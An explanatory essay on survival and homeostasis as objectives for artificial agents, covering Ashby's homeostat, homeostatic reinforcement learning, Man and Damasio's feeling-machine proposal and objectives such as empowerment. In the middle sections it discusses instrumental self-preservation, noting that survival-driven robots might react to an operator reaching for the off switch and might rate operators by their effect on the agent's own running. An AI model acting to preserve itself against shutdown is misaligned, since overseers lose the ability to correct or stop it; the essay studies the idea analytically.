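# Survival, persistence and homeostasis as objectives for artificial agents

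## What does it mean to give an artificial agent survival as its objective?

An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information about its situation and acts in response. Usually a designer gives the agent its task, such as winning at Go, delivering parcels or finding tumours in scans. Since the 1940s, some researchers in cybernetics, artificial life, neuroscience and robotics have explored the idea that an agent's behaviour should instead grow out of the need to keep itself in working order, as an animal's does. Some include the agent's bodily condition in the signal it learns from. Some let agents run and copy the ones that don't fail. Others start from a theory of what living things are, such as autopoiesis, the view that an organism continuously produces its own parts and boundary. Supporters expect sturdier and more flexible machines, and a few expect machines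 to which things matter. Critics expect machines that protect themselves and do little else.

### Reward, set points and viability

Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes a *state*. For a delivery robot this might consist of its position, the charge in its battery and the temperature of its motor. The robot then takes an *action*, such as driving on, waiting or docking at a charger, and receives a number, the *reward*: say 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does, and learning means changing the policy so that more reward comes in over the long run. Late rewards count for less than early ones. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay,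 so that the agent learns to make this sum large:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, a parcel the robot delivers three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, times as much as one it delivers now.

The scheme leaves open where the reward comes from. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that in standard theory the designer of the model decides in advance which outcomes earn reward, and that the theory offers little guidance on that choice. This isn't a serious problem for a parcel robot, but an animal has no designer, so Yoshida and colleagues look for the source of its rewards in its bodily needs.

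*Homeostasis* meets those needs by keeping internal variables within the range in which a system can go on working. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), gave blood glucose as an example. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other damage begins. When glucose falls towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose from its stores, and the animal gets hungry and eats. When it rises too far, insulin makes the liver take glucose back out of the blood. Some of these corrections happen entirely inside the body, while others depend on the world outside. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, but a thirsty antelope has to find a river and a safe way down to it. Ashby saw no difference in principle between the two kinds of correction, so a theory of how the body regulates its temperature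 might also explain behaviour.

The delivery robot can have a simple form of homeostasis. Its limits might be a battery charge of 10 per cent, below which its electronics cut out, and a motor temperature of 80 °C, above which the motor seizes. The designer may also choose target values, or *set points*, of perhaps 70 per cent charge and 40 °C. A robot at 30 per cent and 60 °C has missed both set points but is still *viable*, meaning that every variable it depends on to work is within its limits. If the battery runs out far from the charger, the robot has reached a *terminal state*, in which it can no longer act and receives no further reward. Keeping one variable within its limits can make it harder to do the same for the other. Driving to the charger heats the motor, so a robot that is both hot and nearly out of charge may have to stand still and cool down while its battery drains.

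### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply without referring to what an animal wants. He used the name *essential variables* for quantities, such as blood pressure, that must stay within limits if the animal is to live. A man whose systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon be dead, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. An observer can identify the essential variables by disturbing the animal. A large change in an inessential variable fades away, but a large change in an essential one causes changes in others until the animal has become something very different. By this definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps those variables within their limits. A grown cat behaves adaptively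 when it moves nearer as a fire dies down and away as it flares up, while a kitten that walks into the fire does not yet behave adaptively.

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to explain how a kitten becomes a cat when nobody specifies the right connections in its brain. He completed it in March 1948, according to Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents coming back pushed the magnet in turn. Depending on the strength and direction of these connections, the four magnets either settled at the centre or swung away to the side.

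A second loop adjusted the first. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position gave the connections different values, which Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved one position, then another every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The machine therefore changed its own wiring blindly until it reached settings that kept the magnets within bounds.

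In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that the feedback that had steadied a magnet now drove it outwards. The first new switch position cured the fault by chance. He reversed the connection again, and three positions failed before the fourth worked. He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine, such as tying two magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they could only move as a pair. The magnets ran away, the switches stepped, and the machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. Those settings depended on the fibre, so the machine became unstable again when he removed it. Ashby noted that an ordinary automatic pilot with its connections reversed would keep increasing an aeroplane's roll to the very end, whereas a homeostat would do so only until the roll grew large enough to trigger a change in its settings.

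The homeostat showed that a fully mechanical device, with no description of its goal and no plan for the fault in question, could recover from disturbances its builder had not foreseen. But it had severe weaknesses, and Ashby listed most of them himself. It kept no memory, so if it adapted to one environment and then to another, it usually had to start from nothing on returning to the first. It went from failure to success without improving gradually. It had no defence against a danger that gave no warning before the fatal moment. Its blind search also becomes hopelessly slow when one wiring must suit many environments. Ashby supposed that a given wiring has a one in ten chance of being stable in any one environment, and that finding a stable one takes a second on average. Finding a wiring that suits N environments at once then takes 10ᴺ/10 seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments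 and a billion seconds, or more than thirty years, for ten.

A further limitation is that the homeostat came to no harm when a magnet swung to the side. Ashby had chosen the magnet's position to stand for an essential variable, and he had also chosen the 45-degree limit. Battle's own robot, a wheeled homeostat whose essential variable was the level of light falling on it, was likewise not damaged by the dark. It also found many solutions that Battle calls degenerate, in which it spun on the spot, since staying put is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. He was more interested in a run in which the robot circled the lamp backwards about every 6.7 seconds. Judged by the essential variable, the two solutions were equally good. A requirement to stay within limits rules out a great deal of behaviour, but it may give no basis for choosing among the behaviours that remain.

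### Three places where survival can enter

Survival can be an agent's reward, the criterion for keeping or discarding agents, or a by-product of some other goal. An argument that applies to one of these may not apply to the others.

Suppose first that the designer of the delivery robot writes survival into the reward. The robot might receive 1 for every step on which it is still working. Or it might receive reward for each move towards its set points, which is roughly the definition that Yoshida and colleagues adopt. Parcels no longer come into it. Training now favours viability as a *final goal*, one that an agent pursues for its own sake, as opposed to an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because it serves something else. (Whether a trained policy contains anything that deserves the name of a goal is a separate question, and experiments have to settle it case by case.)

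A designer could instead build a thousand robots with different control programs, reward none of them, and after a month copy the programs of those still running. Survival is then a rule for selecting agents, and need not be represented inside them. Ashby used coughing as an example of an inborn reflex. Natural selection has shaped the reflex because an animal that cannot clear its windpipe is less likely to live, but coughing doesn't require a goal of staying alive. The homeostat is probably another example of survival as a selection rule, since it discarded unstable wirings and kept the first stable one, without maximising a score. Ashby compared this process to natural selection, with patterns of behaviour in the place of animals.

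Survival can also arise as a by-product of another objective, without either of these arrangements. A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels still has a reason to recharge, because it can't deliver anything with a flat battery. The strength of that reason depends partly on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the robot can deliver one parcel per step indefinitely, but will strand itself after 100 steps if it ignores the charger. If γ is 0.9, its whole future is worth 10 parcels at the start, and losing everything after step 100 reduces that value by only about 0.0003 of a parcel. If γ is 0.99, the future is worth 100 parcels and the same loss reduces it by about 37. The loss becomes more significant to the robot with the lower γ as step 100 approaches, but by then the charger may be out of range. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* is a well-known statement of the general argument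 that systems with quite different goals will tend to protect themselves, because most goals are easier to reach if the system keeps running.

The three robots behave differently when survival conflicts with something else. If one last parcel remains and delivering it will permanently drain the battery, the parcel robot delivers it, because it has no later deliveries to save its charge for. The robot with survival as its reward leaves the parcel where it is. The selected robot's behavior depends on which habits happened to keep its predecessors running, and it may drive to the wall where the charger used to be. The robots could also react differently to an operator who reaches for the off switch, for similar reasons.

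### Man and Damasio's proposal

The best-known modern statement of the idea is *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019). Man and Damasio start from the common description of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask "whose goals?" A machine that plays Go well pursues a goal its makers chose. They argue that in a world that changes unpredictably, an intelligent agent should have its own meta-goal of self-preservation, against which it can evaluate everything else it does. In the terms used above, they want survival to be a final goal.

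Man and Damasio would make a robot's body easier to hurt, because they do not think that writing survival into its program would be enough. People keep today's robots powered and at a suitable temperature, so a robot's own behaviour makes little difference to whether it keeps working. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a Science News piece that quotes their article, gives the example of a robot made of soft material with electronic sensors embedded in it. If a cut through the skin threatened what lies underneath, the sensors would detect it and the robot would start a repair. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, can already learn which lip movements go with which speech sounds. Man and Damasio propose that a network could similarly learn which situations outside the robot go with which conditions inside it, so that the robot could avoid harm before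 it happens.

In Damasio's wider theory, feelings signal the body's condition. Closer To Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* describes homeostatic feelings as continuously representing how near the body is to its ideal state. Ashby reported a case that shows what happens without such a signal. A seven-year-old girl, healthy in almost every other way, could not feel pain. On several occasions her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. Her body could be damaged, but she felt no pain to make her move away. A robot would presumably need such a signal as much as it needs a vulnerable body. Whether it would also experience anything is a much harder question, and Man and Damasio are careful about it. Their abstract refers to "equivalents to feeling" and to a source of motivation that machines "might" acquire under certain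 conditions. The engineering argument could succeed even if the robot experienced nothing.

They expect that the robot would cope with situations it was not programmed for, and that, in a sentence quoted by Science News, "Basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed." They suggest that such a robot would not be dangerous if it also had empathy, through an obligatory link between its own feelings and those of others. The article is a proposal, published as a Perspective, and the machines it describes had not yet been built.

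The sentence about values makes a strong claim. Someone still has to choose the robot's materials, decide which variables its sensors report and make departures from the set points count against it, so the makers' choices have only moved to an earlier stage. Man and Damasio could reply that no animal chose its essential variables either, and that the limits of a soft body are at least real. A torn skin stops working whatever limit its designer has written down, which is not true of the homeostat's magnets. This reply makes the robot's needs less arbitrary, but it is not obvious how much that achieves, because having a need is different from judging what is worth doing.

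There are two rival claims about whether a survival objective can give an agent values. The first is that staying viable can ground *value judgments*, which are assessments of things as good, bad or better that can be mistaken and for which reasons can be given. On this view, food, damage and shelter differ in worth to an agent that has to keep itself going, and richer values can develop from that beginning, as Man and Damasio believe human thought developed from the regulation of the body. The second claim is that a survival objective builds in only a drive for self-preservation. On this view, the agent will rate everything, including its operators, by the effect on its own continued running, and calling those ratings "values" only disguises this. Behaviour that looks like caution or curiosity is compatible with both claims. Better evidence for the first would be an agent that could find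 its own assessments mistaken on grounds other than a threat to itself, or one that gave up some of its own safety for something it had come to rate more highly.

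## How is homeostasis turned into a reward?

A robot that is rewarded for each move towards its set points needs a measure of its distance from them. The usual measure comes from a theory of animal motivation that the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943. Hull argued that food rewards a hungry animal because it reduces a *drive*, an inner pressure that grows with need. His theory dominated the psychology of motivation for about two decades and then lost ground. This was partly because it could not explain why animals eat and drink before they are short of anything, or how a light that merely predicts food becomes attractive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) revived the idea by placing it inside reinforcement learning, where a program can learn the whole chain of actions that leads to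 food.

### From internal state to reward

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* starts from a list of internal variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), which for an animal might be glucose, temperature and the concentration of the blood. A second list, H*, holds the set point of each variable. The drive is the distance between the two:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the gaps between each variable and its set point, with each gap raised to the power n. The theory leaves n and m open. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. When both are 1, it is the sum of the gaps. The 2014 article mistakenly calls this second case Euclidean. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the first version of the theory, gets this right.

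Reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one step to the next:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose an agent has two needs, food and water, and m = n = 2. It is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water, so its drive is √(36 + 4), or about 6.32. It eats something worth 5 units of food. It is now short by 1 and 2, its drive is √5, or about 2.24, and its reward is the difference, about +4.09. If it eats the same meal again, it overshoots the food set point by 4 units. Its drive rises to about 4.47 and its reward is about −2.24. The same food in other circumstances gives other rewards:

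| Short of food, water | Drive before | Drive after 5 units of food | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 6.32 | 2.24 | +4.09 |
| 10, 2 | 10.20 | 5.39 | +4.81 |
| 6, 8 | 10.00 | 8.06 | +1.94 |
| 1, 2 | 2.24 | 4.47 | −2.24 |

The delivery robot always earned a reward of 1 for a parcel, but the value of this food depends on the state of the agent that eats it. The same meal gives the hungrier agent in the second row a larger reward and the very thirsty agent in the third row a smaller one. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar patterns in animals. Rats work harder for food after longer deprivation, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

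The formula can also make an agent cautious. An agent that is 10 units short of food and 2 short of water gets a reward of 4.81 from a guaranteed 5 units of food. A coin toss between nothing and 10 units gives it an average reward of 4.10, although the average amount of food is the same. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent could stay in either of two compartments with equal average payoffs, and it learned to prefer the one with less variable payoffs.

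These effects depend on the exponents. With m = n = 2, an agent that isn't thirsty gets a reward of 5 from the meal whether it is 6 or 10 units short of food. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable becomes the square of the gap, and the same meal gives a reward of 35 when the agent is 6 units short and 75 when it is 10 units short. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. In a report published with their article, a referee objected that free parameters like these weaken the theory as an account of what is optimal. That objection seems fair. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the exponents and the set points, which may answer the objection for animals, but an engineer has to choose them for a robot.

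The drive also depends on the units the engineer chooses. The delivery robot with set points of 70 per cent charge and 40 °C has a drive of about 45 when it is at 30 per cent and 60 °C. Measuring its temperature in Fahrenheit raises the drive to about 54 and gives heat more weight relative to charge. A more serious problem is that the drive does not account for the limits of viability. The robot has a drive of 40 both at 30 per cent charge and 40 °C, where it works normally, and at 70 per cent and 80 °C, where its motor seizes. Scaling the variables, or giving each its own exponent, can correct for this, but only if the engineer already knows where the limits are. An older design by Hugues Bersini, from 1994, is closer to Ashby's idea of an essential variable because it punishes the agent when its internal state leaves a predefined viability zone.

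### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

The central result of the theory is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its discounted deviation from the set point as small as it can. The proof takes a few lines. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps. The discounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears as −D₁ when the agent arrives at it and as +γD₁ when the agent leaves, which comes to −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and +γ²D₂, which comes to −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives

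Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the agent can increase the left side only by reducing the sum of discounted drives on the right.

Suppose two agents start at a drive of 10 and reach their set points within three steps, with γ at 0.9. The first goes through drives of 5, 0 and 0, and earns a discounted total of 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. The second goes through 15, 5 and 0, and earns less, 10 − 0.1 × (15 + 4.5) = 8.05, because its route is less direct. If γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the intermediate drives drop out, so the total is the starting drive minus the final one. Both agents then earn 10, even if a drive of 15 brings the second close to death.

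Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount the future to stay stable, and offer this as a reason why they do. The referees were not persuaded. One called it the solution to a problem "that only arises in the proposed formalism", and the algebra supports him. The intermediate states cancel because the reward is the *change* in drive. An agent penalised at every step by the amount of its drive would prefer the direct route even without discounting, since its penalties would total 5 on that route and 20 on the other. In their reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation of discounting. They also accepted another referee's point that the theorem holds only within their framework, because it follows from how they define drive and reward. The theorem doesn't show that real animals maximise anything, but it does guarantee to an engineer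 that an ordinary learning algorithm given this reward is working towards homeostasis.

Why reward the change, then, and not simply penalise the drive? Yoshida and colleagues mention a connection with *reward shaping*, a technique for giving a learning program extra hints along the way without altering which policy is best. The homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

rₜ = −(1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁ + (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁)

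The first part is a penalty proportional to the drive. The second part is a shaping term that, over a long run, adds up to the starting drive whatever the agent does. So the penalty alone and the full homeostatic reward favour the same policy when γ is below 1, but with the homeostatic reward the agent learns immediately whether its last move helped.

The proof also assumes that every path ends at the set point, so no agent in it ever dies. Suppose the delivery robot's motor seizes at a drive of 40. The robot gets no further reward, so it scores the same as one that keeps running forever at a drive of 40, which gets no reward because its drive never changes. If the robot could expect its drive to keep rising, it would score better by breaking down now. Homeostatic reward makes an agent avoid deviation, which in most circumstances will keep it alive, but a designer who wants it to avoid death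 as such has to add a penalty for the terminal state.

One referee raised a related problem, that an animal whose body reaches 45 °C can't recover and so can't learn from the experience. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation. An agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down on each trial. At first the chance of z moves in a row in one direction was 1 in 2ᶻ, so the agent usually turned back early, and after a move increased its drive, it became less likely to go that way again. Over a million trials it never strayed beyond 40 units. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. Keramati and Gutkin take this to show that animals can learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them. That conclusion seems too strong, because the agents could move freely at every level and no level killed them.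 If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one of them would have died.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory had trouble explaining behaviour that deliberately increases a deviation. An animal that shivers at a signal of coming cold pushes its temperature above normal, which should be punishing under the theory. The 2011 paper uses this case as a worked example. Suppose the cold will lower body temperature by 2 °C one step after the signal, and temperature returns to normal one step later. Let the drive be the square of the deviation and γ be 0.9. If the animal waits, its deviations are 0 and then 2, and its discounted drives add up to 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. If it first warms itself by 1 °C, it is 1 °C above normal and then 1 °C below, and the total is 1 + 0.9, or 1.9, so shivering early is better. When γ is just below 1, the best amount of warming is about half the expected drop.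 When γ is exactly 1, every amount is equally good, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

The result again depends on the shape of the drive. If the drive is the plain distance, the penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for waiting and 1.9 for shivering early, so waiting is slightly better. Shivering early is better under the original drive because one large deviation counts for more than two small ones.

Keramati and Gutkin tested the idea against rat data that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. Each day, the experimenters injected the rats with ethanol after a distinctive cue and took their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. It fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that the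 cue had been triggering a warming response in advance. After four days of the cue alone, this response had weakened, and when the injections resumed, part of the fall in temperature returned.

In the simulation, an agent saw the cue and could either start a warming response or do nothing. Ethanol followed an hour later. The value of each choice was the discounted reduction in drive over the next 24 hours. Doing nothing led to a larger deviation and therefore a larger punishment, so the 500 agents came to choose the warming response. As in the rats, the average temperature curve flattened, and the response raised the agents' temperature above the set point when the ethanol stopped.

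In reply to a complaint about fine-tuning, Keramati and Gutkin explained that they had fitted the model's parameters only to the eight training days and then used the same values to predict the rest. That makes the match more impressive, but it is still a modest test of learning, because the agent had only two options and the modellers had built in the warming response. The simulation explains why an animal would come to use such a response once it has one.

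Physiologists call regulation by anticipation *allostasis*. In the version Keramati and Gutkin discuss, a predicted demand moves the set point, so the body feels a deficit early and corrects it by reflex. In their own theory, the set point stays where it is and the animal learns that acting early is worth more. This difference is testable, because their theory predicts that an animal should be able to learn an arbitrary anticipatory action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold, as well as reflexes such as shivering. Yoshida and colleagues regard the two ideas as compatible and note that Keramati and Gutkin's theory could also accommodate a moving set point. They add that an agent that looks far enough ahead may accept a larger deviation for a while if that is the quickest way back, as in fever, when the body lets its temperature rise while it fights an infection.

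### Where animals depart from the theory

Food takes hours to digest, but the dopamine neurons that are thought to carry the brain's learning signal respond to it at once. Animals will not work for food delivered straight into a vein, even though it reduces the deficit as well as food eaten by mouth. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the animal compute its reward from an estimate of what the food will do, based on taste and smell, while its body changes according to what the food actually contains. This fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount to the stomach through a tube. Using an estimate also explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it has calories but provides none. The equivalence between reward and stability then holds only if the estimates are right on average.

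The theory had to be changed again to account for over-eating. The journal's editors had first rejected the article, partly because they considered obesity and drug-taking plainly not homeostatic. The revised version adds a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food, regardless of the animal's need. If the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, a bonus of T on a portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K. A simulated agent that began 50 units below its set point settled at the set point with ordinary food and above it with palatable food. This describes over-eating but does not quite explain it, because the theory does not determine how large T should be or give a reason for it to exist. Keramati and Gutkin also accept that the theory does not yet account for social rewards or curiosity, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability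 for their young.

### Bodies that run down by themselves

Another shortcoming of the original theory matters more for artificial agents. The internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that has reached its set point can stop for good. Discounting also depends on the number of actions, not on how long they take. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed both limitations by making time continuous. The agent's body now follows its own dynamics and uses up food even while the agent rests, so the agent has to keep acting to stay at its set point.

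Reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling at each moment, r(t) = −d′(t), where d(t) is the drive at time t. Integration by parts then does the work that the paired terms did before:

V = d + ln(γ) · J

V is the discounted future reward, d is the present drive, and J is the total discounted drive over the whole future. The logarithm of γ is negative when γ is below 1, so the policy that maximizes V again minimizes J. For γ = 0.9 the logarithm is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 that multiplies the sum in the step-by-step version.

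Laurencon and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a closed two-dimensional space with resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Its muscles tired as it moved, and past certain thresholds it could no longer run, then no longer walk. If it went too long without rest, it could only sleep. The agent started with no knowledge of the space or of its own body. One neural network learned to predict how its body and surroundings would respond to each action, and another learned to estimate J. After training, the second network gave low values of J near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned where to find each resource. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't report how well the agent would have survived.

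A follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), shows the learning more clearly. The agent had to regulate two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and started with very little of either. Its levels at first fell below zero. By about 6,000 steps it was approaching the first set point and by 8,000 the second, and in the longest run, of 14,000 steps, it walked more or less directly between the two resources. The simulation continued even when the levels were below zero, so the agent learned to regulate itself partly from experiences that no real body could survive. Laurencon and colleagues also warn that learning may fail to converge when there are many internal variables.

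In a 2025 review of the field, Yoshida and colleagues argue that the approach lets an agent learn to meet several needs at once without any reward defined outside its body. They expect complex behaviour to appear as a by-product. For example, an agent that needs food has to reach it, so it learns to move its whole body even though movement isn't rewarded. They report that the method already works with camera images as input, with continuous control of simulated limbs, and in a real robot. They see it as complementary to artificial curiosity, which rewards a program for finding things it can't yet predict and could help a homeostatic agent explore. Exploration is harder for such an agent than for an ordinary one, because it has to keep drinking from the water it has found while it searches for food.

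The reward depends on the agent's body, but in both continuous-time simulations the programmers gave the agent its drive function at the start, including the set points, and learning never changed it.

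## What do agents learn when staying alive is all they are rewarded for?

A homeostatic reward contains no information about where food is or how to get it, so an agent has to learn both. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) describes a small experiment on this learning. The agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0. It loses 0.05 units at every step, gains 0.12 when it eats, and dies if its energy reaches 1 or −1. At each step it can rest or try one of three food dispensers. Only one of them holds food, which it delivers on 90 per cent of tries, and the food has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step.

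With these numbers, an agent is unlikely to survive long by luck. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats dies in 20 steps. If it tries dispensers at random, it eats on about 30 per cent of steps, but it needs to eat on about 42 per cent to replace what it loses. If it always finds the right dispenser, it has to rest often enough to avoid dying of overeating. In 2,000 steps, the longest run that Yoshida allowed, the food moves about 20 times, and the agent has to detect each move and search again.

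Yoshida gave every agent the same reward, the decrease in squared distance from the set point, with a small penalty for any action other than resting, but varied what the agents could observe. An agent that observed only its own energy did not survive for long. It could detect that it had just eaten but had no record of which dispenser it had tried, so it lived only while the food stayed in one place. Agents that also observed their last action survived longer, and they did better with the last four energy readings than with one. An agent that observed its last action and its last reward quickly reached the 2,000-step limit. Needing food, which all the agents did equally, was not enough for them to learn to search for it.

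The form of the reward matters when an agent also has to learn to control a body. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) took several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and compared them in agents that had to learn continuous movements. Rewarding the change in drive worked best, as the algebra of reward shaping would suggest.

Agents with several needs at once can develop something like planning. Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025), in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, studied agents that minimise a mixture of homeostatic error and the cost of moving. Where resources were sparse, an agent stocked up on one before it looked for another. Its behaviour consisted of a few simple routines, one for each need, and its internal state determined which one it followed. Changing a set point could abruptly change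 the best strategy, even in the same environment. Adjusting a robot's target charge may therefore give it quite different habits, and what it learned under the old target may not suit the new one.

### Objectives that name no set point

Four other objectives do not use a set point, but they still depend on what the designer lets the agent observe and what counts as its death.

The simplest is a reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 afterwards. An agent that lives for T steps collects

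1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which grows with T. Any two ways of living equally long are equally good. Energy matters only because running out of it is fatal. A closely related version, which Laurencon and colleagues attribute to Yoshida, maximises the probability of surviving a given number of steps.

*Surprise minimisation* rewards the agent for being in familiar states. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, use the reward

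rₜ = log p(sₜ)

where p is a running estimate, built up during the current episode, of how likely the agent is to be in each state. If the agent is nearly always in one state, the logarithm for that state is close to zero, which is the best possible score when there is a finite number of states. A rare state gives a large negative reward. The idea is that organisms survive by keeping a small orderly region around themselves in a disorderly world. A robot that builds a shelter encounters unfamiliar states at first, but afterwards it no longer has to deal with the weather.

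*Empowerment* measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will later observe:

C(s) = max I(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; oₜ₊ₙ)

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, I, between a sequence of n actions and the observation that follows it, taken over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Mutual information measures how much one could infer about either from the other. If the outcome of every action is deterministic and the agent can observe it, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach in n steps. A dead agent has zero empowerment because nothing it could do would make any difference.

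The *maximum occupancy principle* makes varied behaviour the goal. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

E is the average over possible futures. H is *entropy*, a measure of variety that equals ln k when there are k equally likely possibilities and zero when there is only one. The first term measures the variety of the agent's actions, and the second measures the unpredictability of their results, with weights α and β. After death the agent has only one "action" from then on, so both terms are zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV′), where V′ is the average value of the states that action leads to. The agent therefore chooses almost evenly among its actions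 when they all lead to similar futures, and when all but one lead to an early death, it nearly always takes that one.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, survival is only a means to keep exploring. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as an inversion of the usual view that curiosity evolved to help animals find rewards. On the inverted view, food is valuable because it lets the animal keep exploring. Oddly, maximum occupancy and surprise minimisation can both be considered survival objectives, even though agents seek unpredictable paths under the first and predictable states under the second.

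### A safe corner and a risky room

Suppose an agent must choose permanently between a corner, where it can step between two spots and is never in danger, and a room, where it can step to any of eight spots but has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step. The room's floor may be firm, so that the agent reaches the spot it aims for, or slippery, so that it slides to one of the eight at random. Let γ be 0.9, and let empowerment be calculated over one step.

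| Objective | Corner | Room, firm floor | Room, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step alive, total | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Surprise minimisation, best reward per step while alive | 0 | 0 | −2.08 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy (α = 1, β = 0), total | 6.9 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The agent rewarded for each step it stays alive chooses the corner. The surprise-minimising agent also avoids the slippery room, but it could return to the same spot at every step in the room with the firm floor, so its choice between that room and the corner depends on how the designer treats death. If death counts as a rare and unfamiliar state, the corner is better. The empowerment-maximising agent chooses the room with the firm floor, where it can choose among eight outcomes, and avoids the slippery room, where it has no control.

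The maximum occupancy agent enters the room either way, although it can expect to live only about 20 steps there. On the slippery floor its eight actions all have the same effect, but with β at 0 the formula still counts them as separate choices, regardless of effect. If the corner had only one spot and one possible action, the corner's value would be zero, the same as being dead.

Whether the agent takes this risk depends on the discount factor, γ. At a γ of 0.9, it prefers the room as long as the risk of death is below about 22 per cent per step. At 0.99, the limit falls to about 2 per cent, so in this example the agent chooses the corner. A homeostatic agent at its set point would have no preference if neither place changed its energy, unless its designer had added a penalty for dying.

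### Plenty and scarcity

Berseth and colleagues tested surprise minimisation in environments where an agent that does nothing runs into trouble. In the block-stacking game Tetris, pieces pile up unless the player clears them. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In other tests, a simulated humanoid had to keep its balance beside a cliff or while objects hit it. Without any reward for the task, the agents learned to play Tetris, shoot enemies and stay on their feet. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding a reward for low surprise to an ordinary task reward sped up learning more than adding a reward for novelty did.

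They acknowledge that in a static environment the agent may score well simply by staying where nothing happens, which is the "dark-room problem" familiar from debates about the free energy principle. A related weakness appears when the agent observes its own battery level. A sudden fall is surprising, but a steady 20 per cent scores as well as a steady 90. The objective makes the agent resist change, which protects it only if its usual condition is safe.

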